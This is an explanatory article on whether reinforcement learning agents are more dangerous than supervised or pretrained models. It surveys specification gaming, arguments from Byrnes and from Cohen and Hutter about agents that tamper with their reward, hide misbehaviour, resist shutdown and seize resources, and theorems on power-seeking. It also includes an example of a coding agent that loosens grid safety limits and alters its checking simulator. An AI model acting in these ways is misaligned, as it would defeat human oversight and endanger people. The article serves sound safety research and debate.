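# Whether reinforcement learning agents are more dangerous than supervised or pretrained neural networks

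## Learning from examples and learning from reward

Machine learning derives a program's behaviour from data or experience instead of having a person write it. Most machine learning today uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. In supervised learning, the designer has examples of the right output, and training changes the network to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer has only a way of scoring attempts. The system tries things, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

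Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with serious harm from advanced AI systems, disagree about whether RL is more dangerous than learning from examples. The worry is that a capable system trained with RL may come to pursue goals its makers never intended, and do so competently. The question is easy to state when comparing a game-playing program that learned from reward with an image classifier that learned from labels. It is harder to state for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their makers train the same network both ways, one after the other.

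### Training on examples

Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe supervised learning as learning from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct output. In character recognition, for example, $x$ is a small image and $y$ is one of 95 printable characters. The inputs come from a fixed distribution, and a loss function measures how far the learner's output is from $y$. The aim is a low average loss on new inputs from the same distribution.

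For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single example comes to

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A network that gives the correct answer probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that example. One that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a lot.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a language model, applies this loss to a huge body of text. The text comes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the network has to predict the next one:

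$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Word prediction needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the answer. Many people therefore call it self-supervised learning and keep "supervised" for training on human labels, but the arithmetic is the same. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) puts word prediction and image classification in one formal class, "learning from data". Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

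Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and continue training the network with the same loss, now on the tokens of those responses. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes SFT as making tool calls, structured answers and ordinary conversation possible. The examples can vary widely. The SFT data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for instance, range from mathematics and software engineering to role-playing and safety. Pretraining and SFT together make up imitative learning, in which the network learns to produce what its training examples contain. The dataset is fixed throughout, so the network's outputs during training don't affect what it sees next.

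### Training on reward

Barto and Dietterich illustrate reinforcement learning with someone looking for a mobile phone signal. The signal meter shows only how good the current spot is, not where to stand or which way to walk, so the caller has to move around and compare.

The formal version has a few standard parts. At each step the system is in a state $s$ (a chess position, say) and takes an action $a$ (a move). A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r$ is a number that the training process assigns, perhaps 1 for a won game and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

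$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation runs over everything that could happen when that policy acts.

A language model fits this framework without modification because its next-token probabilities are already a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or, in many implementations, the whole response. Training still requires a reward, which most often comes from two sources.

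In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores. The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follows this route from instruction tuning through the reward model to the RL stage itself. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, so that the reward being maximised becomes roughly

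$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{model}}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. For code, the check runs unit tests. The algorithms are the same as in RLHF. Developers often drop the KL penalty for RLVR, though Lambert sees it returning in long runs where the model uses tools over many steps. He also warns that the split between the two kinds of reward is mostly a teaching device, since real training runs mix checks, learned scores and written rubrics.

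### The two updates side by side

Both kinds of training change the parameters by small steps, and the steps look surprisingly alike. With learning rate $\alpha$, the supervised step on a correct answer $y$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient here is the direction in which to change the parameters so that $y$ becomes more likely. REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods that Lambert covers, takes the step

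$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, (R - b) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s).$$

The supervised step used a given answer, whereas this step uses an action $a$ that the policy itself has just produced. This step is also multiplied by the reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, typically an average of recent rewards. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

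Suppose a policy chooses among three actions, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C is the right one. The network computes these probabilities from three raw scores, the logits. For a softmax output (the usual way of turning logits into probabilities), the gradient of $\log \pi(C)$ with respect to the logits is 1 minus the probability for C, and minus the probability for each of the others. A label that names C therefore pushes the logits by

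$$(-0.7,\; -0.2,\; +0.9)$$

every time the example comes up. One step with a learning rate of 1 already lifts C from 0.10 to about 0.32.

If the label is replaced by a reward of 1 for C and 0 for anything else, with no baseline, the push when the policy picks C is exactly the same. But the policy picks C only one time in ten, and otherwise the reward is zero and nothing changes. The average push is therefore $(-0.07, -0.02, +0.09)$, which has the same direction as the supervised push and a tenth of its size. There is about a 35 per cent chance of learning nothing in ten attempts. If C had started at a probability of one in a million, the label would have worked as quickly as before, while RL would have needed a million attempts on average to get its first reward.

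In this toy case, RL is a slow and noisy way to do supervised learning. But if nobody knows that C is right, there is no label to learn from, because a label has to come from a person or text that already has the answer. RL needs only a way of recognising success, so it can learn to do things its designers don't know how to do. It has to try the worse options too because, as Barto and Dietterich point out, a learner can't tell that an action is better than the alternatives by inspecting that action alone.

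The system also produces its own training data. Once C has become more likely, it appears more often in the next batch, and whatever follows from C becomes available for training. The policy can receive a large reward for behaviour that no person ever wrote down, but only if it produces that behaviour first. In the analysis by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the central point is that a learner of this kind raises its reward by changing the distribution of what happens in the world, whereas the choices of a learner from data don't affect the distribution it faces. Learning only from what the policy produces also causes a practical problem. In a common method, the model attempts one problem several times, and the group's average reward is the baseline. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight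 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert's lecture lists several projects that keep mainly problems the model already solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

Finally, reward depends on outcomes and reinforces whatever produced them. If the automatic check in the example is flawed and gives a reward of 1 for B as well as for C, though the designer wanted only C, the average push becomes $(-0.21, +0.14, +0.07)$. The unintended action gains twice as fast as the intended one because the policy was already trying it twice as often. Wrong labels also teach wrong answers, but those answers have to be in the dataset, where somebody could in principle find them. A flaw in a check stays hidden until the system happens to trigger it. Longer tasks add to the problem, because several common algorithms give every token of a response the same credit, and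 a solution that reaches 77 by a muddled route receives the same reward as a clean one.

### What counts as reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and one of the main proponents of the view that RL is dangerous, uses a loose definition of RL. Under this definition, a system's outputs can be better or worse, but there is no ground truth, even afterwards, about what any particular output should have been, so the system has to explore and also exploit what it has found. This includes programs that learn to win at board games but excludes base models and image classifiers, because their training data contains the right outputs.

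Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reinforcement learning. Some researchers apply the term to almost any task with a measure of success. Any supervised problem can be rewritten as an RL problem by rewarding low loss, though not every RL problem can be rewritten as a supervised one. Other researchers use the term so narrowly that they exclude systems that plan with a model of the world.

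That last exclusion concerns the distinction between model-free and model-based RL. A model-free method, such as REINFORCE, adjusts the policy directly from the rewards. A model-based method has, or learns, a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to look ahead before choosing. The standard example is MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned its own model of each game. Byrnes counts both kinds of method as central cases of RL.

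RL can also be online or offline. In online RL, the system trains on new attempts produced by its current policy, while in offline RL it trains on a fixed record of scored attempts, perhaps by an older model or by people. Concerns about exploration apply less to offline RL, because the system doesn't generate its own data. The large RL runs on language models are online, or nearly so, and mostly model-free in the sense that no separate planner searches over a world model. The term "model-free" is debatable here, though, because a network trained on much of the internet may have learned a world model of its own.

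### Goal-directedness

Much of the argument depends on whether a system is goal-directed. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected outcomes, and when circumstances change, it changes its actions to reach the same outcome. For example, if the usual corridor in a maze is blocked, a goal-directed maze-runner finds another way to the cheese, while one that has learned a fixed series of turns walks into the wall.

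Researchers have tried to turn this into a measurement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom talk of goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Its measure is how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system optimises a given utility function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks near-optimal for many sparse reward functions, meaning ones that pay out in few situations. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the property from skill:

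$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

If random behaviour scores 20, full use of the system's capabilities would score 80, and the system actually scores 65, then its GD is 0.75. A system with poor capabilities still gets a 1 if it uses them fully. None of these measures is generally accepted. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural definitions are too broad unless qualified, because wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese when the cheese is out of reach.

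Although the definitions differ, they all apply to a finished policy, regardless of how it was trained. RL textbooks, by contrast, tend to describe the learner as an agent whose goal is reward. That describes the problem the designer has posed. How the trained network behaves when the corridor closes is a separate, empirical question. Training by reward can produce the runner with the fixed series of turns if the maze never changed, and training on recorded routes can produce the flexible runner if the records came from people who rerouted whenever they had to. RL may still produce goal-directed systems more often, or produce worse goals, but that is a claim about causes and needs an argument.

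### The stages of a current language model

In practice the comparison is now mostly between stages of training a single system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, describes a recent example. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, then put it through "midtraining", two further stages on more selected material such as competitive programming and software engineering. The company then applied SFT, followed by a large online RL run in which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, on about 10,500 processors. The tasks included software engineering, mathematics, web search and professional office work. Reflection also used RL in its safety training.

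Other developers vary the order. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL to a base model without any SFT, then added a short SFT stage back for the full R1. Some training steps are neither clearly supervised learning nor clearly RL. Reflection merged separately trained versions of Beam by on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own text, as in RL, but a teacher model supplies a signal for every token, which is closer to supervision. How much of a finished model's behaviour comes from RL is disputed, and knowing the share of computing power used for RL only partly resolves the dispute.

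People who agree on how these methods work still disagree about how dangerous they are. Byrnes, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, argues that systems that choose their actions by RL or planning will tend to ruthlessly pursue whatever their reward function literally specifies. He mostly exempts today's language models because imitation still drives most of what they do. A related view is that a model that has only learned to continue text is safer because it has no preference about how the world turns out. Critics reply that reward is a signal that modifies a network during training, and that nothing makes the finished network seek it. Others think the danger depends on how much room the training process has to find solutions nobody foresaw, whatever the method. Some think developers have less choice between the methods than it seems, because brains appear to learn by reward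 and any artificial system with the full range of human abilities will probably have to do so as well.

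## The case that reinforcement learning agents are distinctively dangerous

People who think RL is especially dangerous mostly rely on one argument, though they disagree about which step matters most. Its strongest form has five steps.

1. RL makes a system more likely to do whatever raised its reward, whether or not the designer had that behaviour in mind.
2. Nobody knows how to write a reward for real-world activity that would still lead to good results if a system pushed it as high as it could go.
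3. The better a system plans, the more unintended ways of raising the reward it finds.
4. For almost any reward, many of the most effective plans include gaining resources and influence, and stopping people from switching the system off or altering it.
5. A sufficiently capable RL agent will therefore tend to act against human interests once it can get away with it.

Step 1 restates how the training works. Step 4 is known as instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the trained system will keep looking for ways to raise its reward, or something close to it, in situations it never met in training. Many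 critics reject this premise, arguing that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal.

### Unintended solutions in games and simulators

The evidence for steps 1 and 3 comes largely from specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way the designer did not intend. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recounts several classic cases. In one from 1998, a program steering a bicycle received reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it without ever arriving. In a boat race, the designers wanted fast laps but rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

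People wrote those two rewards by hand, but learned rewards have the same problem. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent trained on rewards from a model of human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the model had learned to reward this intermediate step towards the goal.

Byrnes gives the example of a graduate student who wanted a program that could play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The winning program made moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. The student had used an evolutionary algorithm, which produces many variants of a program and keeps the ones that score best. This counts as RL only under a loose definition like Byrnes's, so the example is better evidence about optimising a score by trial and error than about RL specifically, though RL is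 the most common form of it.

None of this did any harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, concedes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the reward. The cases also provide little evidence about step 4, because an agent with no information about anything outside its boat race cannot seek power or try to avoid being switched off.

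### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, a set of questions and answers from 2026, is about what happens when such systems act outside games. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do things like found and run an innovative company. Byrnes claims that an AGI which chooses its actions by RL, or by planning with a model of the world, would tend to be callous and would wipe out humanity if it had the chance. He does not claim that building AGI this way is certain to be fatal, and he thinks a solution probably exists.

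He explicitly excludes today's language models from his argument. He thinks RLVR contributes little to them, but suspects it makes them somewhat more ruthless. He targets projects centred on RL or planning, such as David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, Richard Sutton's Oak Lab and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, as well as attempts to reverse-engineer the brain.

The argument starts from the fact that a reward function is computer code. Nobody can write "be good for people" in Python, so programmers reward something a computer can measure. Byrnes suggests testing a proposed reward by putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it. For example, a reward for each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button seems to reward helpfulness, but an agent ruthlessly maximising button presses could also kidnap the supervisor's children. Many proposed rewards immediately fail this test. Others, such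 as a reward for cooperation or human flourishing, are too vague to turn into code.

Byrnes argues that an RL system may understand what its designer meant and still have no motive to act on it, because no step in any RL algorithm checks what the designer intended. This is his answer to the common objection that a really intelligent system would understand the designer's meaning. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens land on Earth and say that they created humanity but made a mistake, because people were supposed to eat their children, and learning this gives nobody a reason to start doing so.

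Another reply is to have a trained network do the scoring, such as a language model that judges whether the system behaved well. Byrnes expects this to fail because maximising a learned model's output leads to inputs unlike anything it trained on, where its judgements make no sense. For example, images that maximise a classifier's output look like strange patterns. He thinks a clever person with years to practise on a language-model judge would become very good at fooling it.

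One reader suggested using a judge more capable than the system it judges. Byrnes responded with an example from Go, where a system trained with much less computing power can beat a much stronger network that stays fixed. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by tricking KataGo into blunders, without playing Go well. This result doesn't show whether a judge could still be tricked if it could also inspect the system's internal computations, as another reader proposed. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, because an AGI of this kind would invent concepts and technologies that the judge had never encountered. Designers could penalise unfamiliar behaviour, but the penalty would also rule out the inventive plans that were the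 reason for using RL.

When programmers notice specification gaming, they normally change the reward and train again. Byrnes accepts that this works as long as the system can act only inside a game and the programmers can always correct it afterwards. He thinks it fails when the system can foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by appearing to be on the programmers' side. He likewise distrusts laws and markets, because an AGI without any concern for people would cooperate only as long as cooperation benefited it.

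Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives another reason to expect RL agents to hide misbehavior. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends on the system's behavior and its results, not on what the system is thinking, and he holds that such rewards lead to scheming. Such a reward gives the same score to a system that doesn't steal and to one that steals without being detected, so punishing theft can teach either honesty or stealth. He thinks human brains, which he also regards as RL systems, avoid this problem because their reward works differently.

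A system can also learn goals that do not match its reward function. Suppose the reward function penalises something the system has never done. In most model-based designs, that penalty has not influenced what the system values, so a system that understands its own code might delete the penalty before it applies. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it.

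Byrnes grants that RL does not produce perfect maximisers, but says a system can make mistakes, or want something other than the coded reward, and still not care whether people live or die. A system that wants both paperclips and staples is no better for humanity than one that wants only paperclips. If a system wanted nothing at all, he expects developers would keep working until they had one with long-term goals, because hard projects don't succeed without them. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* similarly argues that a planner that keeps finding its way past obstacles almost certainly contains something that steers the world towards particular states.

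Those last two points concern the demands of long and difficult tasks, so they would apply to any language model that could carry out such tasks, however it was trained. Byrnes's claim about the missing concern for people is more specific to RL. A system that imitates people can pick up their decency along with their competence, whereas a system that learns only from reward has to get any decency from the reward.

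### A box, a camera and six assumptions

Byrnes's case depends heavily on step 2, the difficulty of writing a safe reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a capable agent would go wrong even if its reward measured exactly what people wanted.

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent tries to predict its reward, and its experience fits two accounts equally well. The reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the first account is wrong. From then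 on, the agent's best plan is to make sure that the camera sees a 1, whatever the state of the world.

Invented numbers can show why the experiment would tempt the agent. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera account a 10 per cent chance, and running the experiment means giving up one step's reward. If the camera account is right, the agent gains 0.4 on every later step. Over a horizon of 10,000 steps, the expected gain is $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 9{,}999 \approx 400$, far more than the 0.6 given up. An agent that looks only five steps ahead expects to gain just 0.16, so it doesn't run the experiment. The expected gain equals the loss at a horizon of 16 steps.

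The agent can then always use more energy to further reduce the risk that something, whether an asteroid or a meddling human, will damage the camera or block its view. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

The full argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends each assumption and gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how often it would fail if developers took no care to avoid the problem. The table gives a way to deny each assumption and one of Cohen's estimates for it.

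| Assumption | Who or what denies it | Cohen's optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person | Critics who hold that trained agents don't try to maximise reward, so they don't ask where it comes from | 10% chance that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designs that make the agent pessimistic, or keep its policy close to imitation of people | 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% |
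| 3. The agent has no strong built-in bias against the camera account | The case of an agent that has only ever met chess positions, and takes winning at chess to be the source of reward | 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% |
| 4. Testing the two accounts is possible and cheap | Myopic designs, in which the agent cares only about the near future | 30% chance that it fails for at least 30% |
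| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Physical containment that seals the agent and its operator in together | 15% chance that it fails for at least 10% |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win | Anyone who doubts that AI could overpower people | 5% chance that it fails for at least 1% |

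Cohen defends the first assumption at the greatest length. He imagines an agent that repeatedly faces unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score and then do that, which amounts to deliberately seeking reward. He argues that the agent, having found this strategy useful in games, would try it elsewhere. It is hard to dispute that the agent would seek reward in the games, but the claim that it would do so elsewhere is less secure, because people also seek the score in a new game without caring about the memory cell that stores it. An agent that behaved like them would break the third assumption. Cohen replies that economically useful agents will mostly work in the real world, often with pretrained models of it, so they won't find a physical account of where reward comes from far-fetched.

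The second assumption matters for current practice because the KL penalty in RLHF is one way to keep a policy close to imitation. Cohen agrees that the argument can fail for such designs. But he expects them to become much less useful once RL generally exceeds human performance, which would give developers a reason to drop them.

Cohen is less confident in an off-switch, because the agent could have set up a second program to guard its reward before anyone noticed a problem, and that program would keep running after the agent was switched off. He adds up every route to survival he can think of and gets at most a 61 per cent chance of survival, which leaves at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are one person's judgements, and anyone who thinks trained agents probably don't seek reward will get a very different total.

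### A ban on building long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* by Cohen and Kolt with Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell (2024), draws a policy conclusion from this reasoning. It begins with RL agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Such an agent aims to maximise its reward, which people may at some point withhold, so it has a strong incentive to remove human control over the reward. The paper then extends the claim to "long-term planning agents" in general, since any system that pursues a goal over a long period has a reason to prevent interference.

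Regulators usually ask a developer to test a product and show that it is safe. The researchers think this can't work for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, gives the reason: to learn whether an agent would escape human control given the opportunity, testers would have to give it the opportunity. A test without a real opportunity is safer, but a capable planner might recognise it and behave well. The paper concludes that governments should not permit developers to build such agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. It also proposes mandatory reporting.

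"Sufficiently capable" is hard to define. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter had suggested banning agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include people. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes judging a system by how long a sequence of actions it carries out on its own rather than by the scale of its computing. Neither criterion refers to reward, so either rule would cover planners built without RL and exempt many RL systems, including the chess player in Cohen's own counterexample.

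### What the theorems establish

Several mathematical results support parts of the argument. Most use the formal framework of RL, but they describe the effect of maximising a reward by any method.

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when a stand-in reward, or proxy, is safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Their main result is that if the system can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return.

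The reason is geometric. The expected return of a policy is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. This is a linear function of the frequencies. Two linear functions that point in even slightly different directions disagree about some small change, and a sufficiently flexible policy can make that change. The theorem doesn't say how much true reward the system would lose, or whether training would ever find the bad policy. If the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

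*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) studies how optimising a proxy reward can end up lowering the true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, an assistant might be able to do useful work and also write flattering reports. The true reward counts a unit of work as 1 and a unit of flattery as −0.2, while the proxy counts work as 1 and flattery as +0.2. At first, following the proxy mostly means doing more work, and both scores rise. When the assistant can't do any more work, the proxy can still rise through flattery, and the true score starts to fall. The paper derives a rule for stopping before that happens, but the rule requires a bound on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward. The decline appeared in only some of the environments tested. Nothing in this explanation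 is specific to learning from reward, and a program that searched through ready-made plans for the highest proxy score could have the same problem.

Marklund and colleagues show how a very small error can produce the worst possible result. In their example, an agent starts in a "common" state with a reward of 0. From there it can move, with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step, to an "instrumental" state with a reward of −1. It can stay in that state indefinitely or move to a "terminal" state with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state. If $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the proxy reward gives the instrumental state +1, because people see it as progress, then cycling earns about 0.21 per step on the proxy, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1. An agent that maximises the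 proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

The agent on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge did much the same thing. The paper also explains why a reward model might contain the error. When people choose between two short stretches of behaviour, they consider where each is leading, but the standard method of learning a reward assumes that they count only what has happened so far. If people compare single steps and the data is unlimited, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as the reward. An AI therapist with such a reward might keep getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never build up to the longer periods that would cure it. Similarly, a system that earned reward for each step towards being switched off could have a reason never to finish shutting down.

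This result is the closest of these to RL as developers practise it, because RLHF learns its reward from comparisons, but it is proved only for a three-state example. The researchers expect the problem in any environment where the best states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. They leave a general proof to future work.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves theorems about step 4. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single final state in which someone has shut it down, or right, to a choice of three other final states. If the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four, going right is optimal three times out of four. The paper extends this result to environments with certain symmetries, proving that for most reward functions the optimal policy keeps more options open and avoids shutdown. The proof concerns optimal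 behaviour in a known environment and does not cover training.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that results like this are too weak to support the argument for catastrophe. An agent may have reason to keep its options open but no reason to seek enough power to disempower humanity. The counting also gives every reward function equal weight, although developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner's theorem makes it unsurprising that a capable maximiser would resist shutdown if nobody had designed its goals with shutdown in mind. It does not establish how likely a particular training process is to produce such a maximiser.

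*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* tries to bring catastrophe itself into the mathematics. It compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose actions come from an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. Write $V_0$ for the best expected value available to the first kind of system, $\bar V$ for the second, and $\bar\sigma$ for the spread of the second's results. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold

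$$V^\dagger \in [\,\bar V + \bar\sigma/2,\; V_0\,].$$

Its main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that a reward must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. The researchers argue that in complex environments this minimum is prohibitively large. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and has to keep outages down. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator that is supposed to catch the change. Designers could patch that failure, but they can't list all the others in advance.

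The theorem assumes that most outcomes a powerful optimiser could reach are much worse than the present, which is close to what sceptics dispute. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward exactly. The conclusion changes for less capable agents, and the paper shows that limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

It also draws a different line from the one between RL and supervised learning. It calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves, as imitation does. RL can use either. *MONA* (2025) tests the difference in a small grid world that resembles Cohen and Hutter's example. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can push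 in a second if it blocks the camera first. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the detour always loses less reward than the extra box adds, and blocking the camera is the best policy for the reward as written. MONA, which is still RL, instead trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, so the later reward for the second box doesn't reinforce blocking the camera. But the approval in the experiment came from a policy that the researchers had computed from the reward they really intended, and nobody has such a policy for real-world tasks.

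## The case that models trained only to predict are safer

If RL is dangerous because it rewards outcomes, developers could avoid the danger by not rewarding them. Training a network to reproduce recorded text does not reward it for the effects of its output, so the training does not favour unforeseen ways of producing those effects. Some researchers would therefore rather build advanced AI from predictive models, even if the resulting systems are weaker.

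### Imitation and open-ended reinforcement learning

The 2023 essay *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* set out this view. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, by the same author, restated it in December 2024. By then OpenAI had reported using RL to train o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The essays argue that training a model only to predict text puts little pressure on it to exceed human ability and does not reward it for planning ahead, and that such a model reasons in words people can read.

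Chess illustrates the claim about ability. A network trained to predict human moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, a program that was trained to win and so could improve past human level. Likewise, learning a fact does not improve a language model's predictions if nobody has ever known that fact and it has no effect on what people write.

The author accepts that language models could still surpass human level, and they have more room to do so than the chess example suggests. Predicting a text can take more knowledge than writing it did. To predict the results of a chemistry paper from its methods, a network would need to know how the reaction turns out, whereas the chemists only had to observe it. Predictors can also produce good behaviour by combining parts of poor examples. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 model, learned to predict random walks on a graph and their scores. When researchers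 asked it for a high-scoring walk, it produced short, direct paths.

The 2023 essay's discussion of planning compares two models. Model A gives satisfactory answers, and Model B can also write text that later helps it carry out a plan no human would understand. Next-token prediction gives B no advantage over A. Rewarding the final result might give B an advantage, because early tokens then get credit for what they make possible later.

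The claim about readable reasoning concerns chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. To hide a plan there, a pure language model would have to form the plan within the computation for a single token, encode it in innocent-looking words and decode it in later steps. Training on prediction doesn't reward this, but RL on final answers reinforces whatever tokens preceded a right answer, including tokens that look like ordinary reasoning but carry extra information. One commenter objected that the text shows only a small part of the computation in any language model, however it was trained. Another thought RL on chains of thought might be safer, because developers who avoid it would need a more capable base model to reach the same ability.

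The 2024 essay objects to what it calls open-ended RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems in order to make it more capable. The author considers this training more dangerous on real-world tasks than on mathematics. The essay does not object to RLHF as long as it adds little to a model's capabilities. A commenter asked why RLHF, which also scores whole responses, wouldn't teach planning too. The author replied that planning helps a model solve a hard problem but does little to help it write a passage that a reader will like. That is plausible for a single short answer, but less so for a long conversation in which steering the user could increase the reward. RLHF and open-ended RL are also hard to separate in practice, since real training runs mix several kinds of reward.

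### A loss with nothing to game

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gave a more technical reason to prefer supervised training for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose that during training an automatic program compares the oracle's output with a stored label, and nobody and nothing else sees the output. Then the oracle has no supervisor to deceive and no elaborate scoring process to exploit. It also can't make its own predictions come true, because nobody acts on them.

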